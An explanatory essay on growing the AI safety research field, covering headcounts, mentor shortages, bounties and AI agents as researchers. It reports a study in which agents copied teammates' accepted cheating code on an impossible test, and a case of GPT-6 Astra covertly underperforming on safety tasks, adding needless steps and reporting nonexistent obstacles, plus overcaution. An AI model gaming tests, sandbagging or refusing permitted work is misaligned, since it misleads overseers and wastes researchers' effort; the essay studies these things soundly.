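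The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors took, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times and never received an acceptance. They responded to the reviews mainly by adding caveats, and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. An agent that used GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions, so a larger crowd of these agents might have just repeated them.

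Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the results and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues chose this grading method because ordinary conference review is unreliable. When two committees at one leading conference judged the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Anyone who can generate papers easily could submit hundreds and announce only the acceptances.

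Agents have done somewhat better where progress can be measured simply. In the nanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, Prime Intellect let several models compete without internet access. Some did far better than others, but none produced a fundamentally new method. Human participants had produced one in October 2024, when Keller Jordan and his collaborators introduced Muon, which cut the record training time by 21%. Laboratories later used Muon to train much larger models.

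The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected roughly this pattern, with engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The pattern may not last, because all these tests used models that newer ones have overtaken.

Agents can also speed up a field without inventing much. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that research by AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR (2026) had pointed out earlier that such an estimate depends on separating AI's contribution from those of human researchers and computing power.

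The Decoder reports that Anthropic says people at the company make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. But a few decisions can matter more than all the others. Kirgis and colleagues' two agents, for example, both made many competent choices after giving up on the parts of the question that would have made their papers worth publishing.

### How cheating spread among agents

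The commenter who opposed rapid growth in AI safety feared that a crowd of researchers would settle on a misleading measure of success. Vaid (2026) studied something similar in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. Agents were forbidden to write code just to pass that test and were told to report a task that couldn't be done.

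When agents worked alone, only 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier programs, and an automatic check labelled each program accepted or rejected. Among agents who had seen an accepted program that cheated, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheating program but left it in the record, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated.

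Group size alone had almost no effect on cheating. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and only two of 159 in teams of 256 did. Cheating spread in large groups because agents could see one another's work. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw programs by six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

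Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning and two after a second. But once a cheat had passed the check, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid suggests accepting a program only after it passes hidden tests, much as the organisers of the genomics contest kept some of their data secret.

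The experiments had no human participants, so they can't show how quickly bad practice would spread among researchers. Nearly all used copies of a single model, which makes it more likely that conditions that lead one agent to cheat will lead the rest to cheat too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the same situation, and some human researchers would also refuse. The accepted cheats may have led to more cheating partly by showing agents how to pass an otherwise impossible test.

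The parallel is still worth taking seriously. Vaid cites psychological research in which people broke rules more often after seeing signs that others had done so. Scientists also read one another's published work, and their careers depend on what journals and funders accept, a pressure the agents didn't face. If people behave even roughly like these agents, whoever sets the standard for acceptable work early on may affect a field's honesty more than the number of people who join it.

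## Staffing AI safety research

In 2022, when Woods and Ace called for tens of thousands of AI safety researchers, they counted about 150 people doing technical work. The field has grown considerably since then, and it has far more applicants than it can take. Much of the debate is now about whom to admit and who will train them.

### Counting the field

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022), Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 300 full-time technical workers, plus 100 people in other work such as policy. In 2025 he raised his estimates to about 600 technical workers and 500 in other work.

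He listed the organisations he knew of and used their team pages, LinkedIn and published research to guess how many full-time safety staff each had. The 2025 list had 70 technical organisations. This method misses people who spend only part of their time on safety, and many academics. In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he suspected that academic work had grown faster than the new organisations he was counting.

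McAleese's growth rates are less reliable than his totals. To draw the curve for technical staff, he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. A researcher active in 2015 remembered at most 30 colleagues then, and McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high. If the early figures are too high, his fitted growth rate of 21% a year is too low.

Another reader noticed that his figures for past years kept rising as he revised them, and inferred that he was still missing people. The true total was perhaps 50–100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical workers in 2025. But the old figures rose partly because he had changed his assumption about organisations' early size, so the undercount may be smaller.

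There seems to be no comparable count for 2026. Growth of 21% would bring the number of technical workers to about 730. Two organisations that train people for the field wrote in April 2026 that it had "a few thousand researchers", so they must be using a looser definition.

The field also looks larger when measured by published papers. One count used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It classed 0.3% of the 2019 papers and 8.3% of the 2026 papers as AI safety. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 from 2026 that the researchers could check. Most of the growth has therefore come from people outside the organisations on lists like McAleese's. However, the category is broad and includes work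 that some safety researchers would consider irrelevant.

### Who trains the newcomers

MATS, one of the best-known training programmes, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, when it took about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application. Anthropic chose 32 people from more than 2,000 applicants for one round of its fellowship. But more than twenty research fellowships together expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times the number of technical workers McAleese counted in 2025.

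Yet organisations in the field struggle to fill posts. Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluation group METR, said the group could raise the money to grow many times over but couldn't find the people, even at salaries of up to $503,000. METR had 35 staff at the time, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of her interview with Business Insider.

The explanation is a shortage of mentors. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a lack of senior people able to supervise others. Organisations can't spare anyone to train beginners, so they hire only people who can already work alone, and beginners have nowhere to learn to do so. These are impressions from a small sample, gathered by an organisation that trains newcomers and asks for donations to do it, but METR's difficulty is consistent with them.

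To see how this limits growth, suppose each supervisor takes on three newcomers, one of whom is ready to supervise others after three years. The number of supervisors then doubles every three years, or grows by about 26% a year, however many people apply. The figures are invented, but supervision does limit growth unless the field can bring in supervisors from elsewhere. At McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year, a field of 600 would take about 15 years to reach 10,000.

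The shortage also affects selection. The managers most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or that of a trusted colleague. They found that a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. Some wanted four-week work trials, which would let them try out four or five times as many people but produce less research. Such trials would resemble the Good Judgment Project's method, although four weeks of research is much weaker evidence of ability than a year of scored forecasts.

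### The case for many more researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued in 2023 that almost nobody was working seriously on alignment. He wrote that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning, and that about seven of the 400 people at OpenAI worked on aligning systems more capable than their supervisors.

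The ratio depends heavily on what one counts. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a 2026 Bloomberg column in Mint, reports the research firm Glass.ai's count of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Three of the companies said the count was too low but declined to give their own figures.

| Measure | Safety | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's estimate for the world, 2023 | 300 researchers | 100,000 researchers | 1 in 333 |
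| Glass.ai's count at four AI companies, 2026 | 373 staff | Over 11,000 staff | About 1 in 30 |
| Papers at two leading conferences, 2026 | 999 papers | 11,979 papers | 1 in 12 |

These ratios can't show how many people alignment needs, because that depends on the problem, not on the size of the rest of the industry. Aschenbrenner made the better argument that the effort put into alignment so far wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4. The lack of a solution is therefore almost no evidence about whether one exists, in his view. Woods and Ace make the same point but add an unsupported figure.

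He also asked for the best machine-learning researchers in the world and a programme on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce COVID-19 vaccines. The success of established scientists who entered a subfield after its star died offers some support for this approach. Established researchers also need less supervision than beginners.

Growth carries risk, however. With nearly 1,000 papers at two conferences and more elsewhere, the field is probably larger than the smallest fields Chu and Evans described, but it is still far smaller than the largest, where they found the most stagnation.

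### Bounties instead of mentors

Boyd Kane, who was about to join MATS, proposed a way around the shortage of mentors. He complained that the programmes were rejecting people who could have done useful work, simply because nobody had time to supervise them. He did not object to a low acceptance rate in itself.

Kane suggested a public list of research questions with a cash prize for answering each one. Anyone could try, and the limit would be money instead of mentors' time. Even a small prize would show a beginner that an experienced researcher thought the question worth several months' work. An answer would also be good evidence of ability in a job application.

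Someone still has to judge the answers, and Kane considered using a prediction market for this. A funder would bet that no paper answering the question would reach a set number of citations. Researchers with an answer would bet the other way shortly before publishing it, and collect the funder's money if other people cited the paper that many times.

One MATS mentor replied that checking answers takes so long that bounties would hardly relieve the shortage. Questions that are both important and precise enough for a prize are also hard to write. The mentor expected an hour of mentoring to produce more research than an hour of setting and judging bounties. Another reader pointed out that prizes are paid only after the work is finished. This reader could have lived on a grant of £40,000 a year while trying for a £20,000 prize, but couldn't work unpaid for nine months in the hope of £60,000.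 Citations are also a poor way to judge research, because they favour people with well-connected colleagues.

The record of open contests mostly supports the mentor, since the successful ones had clearly stated problems and answers that were easy to check. Kane's own examples, such as bounties for software and security flaws, support the mentor too. Bounties therefore seem promising for safety questions that are similarly clear and easy to check, such as whether anyone can get past a particular monitoring system. They would do little for the larger questions on which experts can't yet agree what an answer would look like.

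### Founders, and the quality of recruits

Ryan Kidd of MATS argued in 2025 that the field undervalues people who start organisations, compared with people who write research. He wanted the field to grow ten to a hundred times larger within eight years, which requires growth of 33% to 78% a year, well above McAleese's 21%. Kidd thought founders were the way to achieve this because each new organisation creates jobs for others. He acknowledged that, as a founder, he had a stake in this view.

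Like the defenders of Woods and Ace's post, Kidd imagined many separate organisations, but the benefit depends on those organisations being different from one another. One critic of Kidd's proposal feared that encouraging people to become founders would produce a fifth company doing evaluations and a fourth doing interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Another thought that a safety organisation has no customers to judge it, so it learns mainly whether it pleases funders and AI companies.

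Kidd expected selective programmes to keep out weak recruits. Habryka replied that strict selection encourages gaming, because rejected applicants who feel they deserve a place learn to imitate whatever the selectors look for. Habryka thought that the typical MATS participant had clearly got worse, and that half the participants could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

Kidd disputed this. He pointed to the falling acceptance rate and said that mentors' ratings, coding test scores and job placements had all improved. Habryka answered that one would also expect the acceptance rate to fall if more people were trying to game the process.

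Habryka is right that the acceptance rate proves little. Suppose the best 100 of 1,000 candidates each apply to one programme and get in, while the other 900 each apply to ten and get in nowhere. The programmes would accept only 1.1% of the 9,100 applications, but they would admit a tenth of the candidates.

Recruits can also get weaker as selection gets stricter. If ability among applicants follows a bell curve and selectors' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with ability, taking the top third gives recruits who are on average about 0.55 standard deviations above the average applicant. Taking the top 4.3% raises this to about 1.06. If publicity has meanwhile lowered the average applicant's ability by more than half a standard deviation, the new recruits are weaker on average than the old ones.

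Kidd's measures mostly concern skill at machine-learning research, which he said most mentors now want, while Habryka cared more about whether people understood the problem and chose their work accordingly. A participant in both the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts thought quality had fallen slightly, although the fourth had more very weak participants. This person had met some people in the eighth cohort who had hardly thought about the danger, but believed most were seriously concerned.

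No one has published data that would settle the question. Kidd suggested following graduates of several programmes over time. A programme could learn more by choosing at random among its borderline applicants and, some years later, comparing those it admitted with those it turned away.

### Where the recruits end up

Kidd's critics also doubted that recruiting more people always helps safety. One had helped run recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, between 2018 and 2020. This critic's clearest effect on any participant was to lead one to leave a job outside machine learning and work on capabilities at OpenAI. The critic still thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm.

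A single story can't show how common this is. MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that 10% founded safety organisations. The 80% includes people in safety jobs at AI companies. Habryka thinks many of those jobs do harm, because people who hold them come under pressure to understate the danger, while Kidd would like more safety researchers inside the companies. They disagree about the value of the jobs, so better employment records wouldn't settle the question.

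Recruits who go into capabilities research could cancel out a safety programme's gains. Suppose that out of 100 recruits, 80 each add one unit of progress on safety, while the other 20 go into capabilities research and each set safety back by four units. The programme then makes no net progress. Nobody knows how large that harm is, and a recruit does little of it if the company could easily have hired someone else. But the possibility of such harm weakens the strong-link case for many attempts.

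### Researchers whose work does not add up

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, objected to relying on large numbers of researchers for a different reason. In his experience, the work of leading alignment researchers doesn't combine. Each able newcomer with a vision of the problem sets off in a new direction, and Soares did not see how two of the best-known programmes, Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Paul Christiano's, sped each other up. He thought that assistants and administrative support might make one leading researcher twice as fast, but his own attempts to get several to work in the same direction had failed.

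He illustrated the problem with a deliberately crude model in which every vision succeeds after 30 years of work, so adding visionaries doesn't shorten the 30 years.

One reader replied that the result changes if success is a matter of chance. If the time each path takes follows an exponential distribution with an average of 30 years, the first of *n* independent paths succeeds after 30/*n* years on average. Ten researchers on ten paths would then need three years on average, the same as if they had combined their efforts perfectly. But this distribution makes a newcomer as likely to succeed in the first month as a veteran is in any later month, which can't be right if people have to learn the subject first.

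A model between the two is more plausible. Suppose each path needs ten years of groundwork, followed by a random period that averages twenty years. The expected time to the first success is then

10 + 20/*n* years

One researcher would take 30 years, ten would take 12, and a hundred would take 10.2, so adding researchers beyond the first ten saves little time.

All three calculations assume that every path eventually works. If only one path in fifty does, the chance that at least one researcher is on a path that works is 18% with ten researchers and 87% with a hundred. Soares accepted that extra people help a little. Even if his argument is right about speed, the number of researchers could matter much more for whether anyone succeeds.

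His argument also gives little reason to concentrate resources on a few leaders, since he thought those resources could only double a leader's speed. It gives more reason to start many different lines of work early, as experimenters did before the Wrights flew.

Soares was describing people who set their own direction. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 MATS report, calls them Connectors. It distinguishes them from Iterators, who run experiments within an existing agenda, and Amplifiers, who manage and communicate. Employers at the time mostly wanted Iterators, whose work does build on other people's. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations that MATS Research interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the experiments.

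Training programmes may not be producing researchers who develop new agendas. A researcher who had mentored at MATS recalled spending a 2017 internship mostly sitting and thinking, and producing only a few blog posts. Participants now need a finished project to impress employers, so they choose questions they can answer in three months. For the most recent cohort, the mentor picked people who seemed content to think without producing anything. More fellowship places won't yield new agendas if every participant has a reason to avoid attempting one.

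### Forty top scientists

Some people would skip gradual growth and launch a crash programme. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* describes a hypothetical one that begins when governments and leading scientists realise that dangerous AI is only months or years away. It would have tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI scientists.

The writer doubted that it would work with current knowledge. Few top scientists would want to join, whatever the pay, without more agreement on what the problem is. Even forty of them with unlimited money probably couldn't solve it in a few years, because conceptual work is hard to divide. The writer therefore wanted researchers to prepare for such a project by making the danger clearer and narrowing the possible approaches.

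A commenter explained that the atomic bomb was easier to plan than alignment research because the main unknowns were how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and how fast a plant could separate it. If a bomb needs 50 kilograms and the plants produce 25 a year, the first bomb will be ready in two years. This estimate leaves out the problems with plutonium and xenon, but a uranium bomb didn't depend on solving them. Nobody can make a similar estimate for alignment, because nobody knows what quantity to base it on.

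Forty excellent people might still make more progress than forty average ones, but money and urgency may not be able to replace a roadmap. The Manhattan Project supports this doubt, since Frisch and Peierls did their decisive calculation before the project had its large budget.

### Recruiting professors and their groups

*Industrializing a small field*, a proposal from August 2026, draws a different lesson from the atomic bomb project. Vannevar Bush recruited a handful of senior academics, who mobilised the rest, instead of waiting for applications. The proposal urges safety funders to likewise seek out people who already work on closely related problems and ask what they would need to switch.

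Its example comes from research on verifying that AI developers keep their agreements. This research borrows a framework from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell that deals with cheats who want to avoid getting caught. The writer found no public sign that any safety funder had offered Aumann and Lindell money to continue. The writer argues that entire computer science groups could change their focus with enough funding.

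This idea fits the earlier evidence better than most. A professor who brings a research group can also supervise it, so the field gains mentors along with newcomers. InnoCentive's results suggest that someone from a neighbouring field may already have most of an answer. Paying for new posts would also reduce the danger of the crowding that followed the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in America. The main risk is that professors will relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it. Funders would need experts to detect this, and the field is short of them.

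The British government's Alignment Project is the largest recent test of something similar. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in 2025, when AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said alignment was progressing too slowly compared with AI development. The project began with £15 million. Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest philanthropic funder, had given roughly $12 million to technical alignment and oversight the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

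By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and its first 60 grants went to projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists individual grants of £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing power and expert advice.

UK AISI's project combined a wide pool of applicants with careful selection. Anyone could apply, including people just beginning to explore the subject. Applicants first submitted short proposals, and those shortlisted spent four weeks improving their plans with a research sponsor. Several grants went to cryptographers. Working with a sponsor is a sensible way to help outsiders aim at the right problem, though it uses up experts' time, as all mentoring does.

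It is too early to judge the research. The government expected to open a second round, but UK AISI now thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It does plan other academic grants. A professor would want to know that the money will last before moving a whole group into a new field.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI tried the elite approach in July 2023, when it promised 20% of its computing power to a new Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder and co-creator of AlexNet. The team planned to use AI to help solve alignment. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes its goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which could then work on systems too capable for people to supervise.

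Within a year both leaders had left, and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike said at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He now leads a team at Anthropic with much the same aim.

The episode is poor evidence about what a small, selected team can discover, because the team didn't last long enough. It does show that choosing excellent people isn't enough if they depend on an organisation with other priorities. Groves secured scarce materials for Oppenheimer's physicists, whereas a safety team inside a company has to compete for chips with colleagues whose work brings in revenue.

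### Where one failure is enough

The positions so far mostly concern the search for new ideas, where a useless paper wastes little more than the time people spend on it. Safety researchers also test models before release, protect them from theft and build the safeguards that users rely on, and a single failure in this work can matter more than many successes.

Large groups are good at finding flaws, because only one person has to find each flaw and can usually demonstrate it. If each tester has an independent 1% chance of finding a given flaw, 20 testers will find it 18% of the time, and 300 will find it 95% of the time. Enthusiasts can take part without much supervision. But the testers need to differ from one another. Two teams that each miss 10% of dangerous capabilities will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they use the same tests.

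In security, by contrast, adding people can increase the risk, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose each employee with access to a model's weights, the numbers that define it, has a one in 1,000 chance each year of leaking them by accident or on purpose. With 50 such people, the chance of a leak in a year is about 5%. With 1,000, it is 63%. Selection and limits on access therefore matter more than adding staff, although the field is also short of specialists. A review of hiring in April 2026 cites an analysis in which nearly half the AI company job posts on one careers site required security skills, yet few training programmes teach them.

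Putting safeguards into a product is also hard for newcomers. The managers told MATS Research that making a model less harmful mustn't make it worse at following instructions, coding or getting facts right. The work requires experienced software engineers who know the company's systems, so companies tend to fill these posts from their own staff. This resembles Kremer's O-ring model.

A funder can therefore favour many independent attempts in one part of the field and strict selection in another. McAleese's totals combine all these kinds of work, so they can't show which part is short of people.

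### AI agents as safety researchers

If mentors are scarce and AI agents are cheap, agents might do much of the research. AI companies increasingly expect to need them. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that the companies fear people will otherwise be "left in the dust" as AI speeds up AI development.

AI agents can already do well on a safety problem with a clear score. TokenFeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world* describes how Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on getting a weak model to teach a stronger one, a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AI more capable than themselves. In five days and for $18,000, the agents beat a human team and came close to a perfect score. Anthropic then tried the winning method on one of its production models and found no statistically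 significant improvement, because the test didn't represent the real problem well enough.

More worryingly, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling the researchers. They noticed it adding unnecessary steps, dropping solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model, according to IT之家's Chinese account of the findings, *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

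To test this, OpenAI prepared pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored about the same on both.

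Open refusals explained little of the difference, since the gap was still 5 percentage points without them. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also removed every case in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI's best guess is that training had made Astra overcautious about tasks that look dangerous, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring. The company found no evidence of a plan to obstruct safety research, but it couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in the written reasoning, and it hasn't identified the exact cause.

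At these rates, a safety team would need about 1.6 times as many runs to complete the same number of items. Hidden failures are a bigger problem than the extra runs. A researcher who believes the agent tried properly may conclude that a promising method doesn't work and abandon it. Running a thousand copies could mislead the researcher further, because if every copy failed, that would look like strong evidence against the method.

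OpenAI's automatic monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and people noticed it first. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes Soares's view that such a surprise is a reason to back off from letting AI improve itself. A narrower conclusion is that agents can't yet relieve the shortage of experienced researchers, because someone has to know what good work would have looked like. The managers in the MATS interviews had seen the same need for experience in ordinary programming, where senior engineers caught an agent's bad designs and junior engineers often accepted them.

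The problem may be temporary. When OpenAI experimentally removed the changes that one training dataset had made to Astra, the gap disappeared, though the company doesn't consider this a normal fix or proof of the cause. Until developers can reliably prevent such behaviour, a safety team has reason to repeat important experiments with models from different developers, and to have an experienced person closely review any result that would end a line of research.
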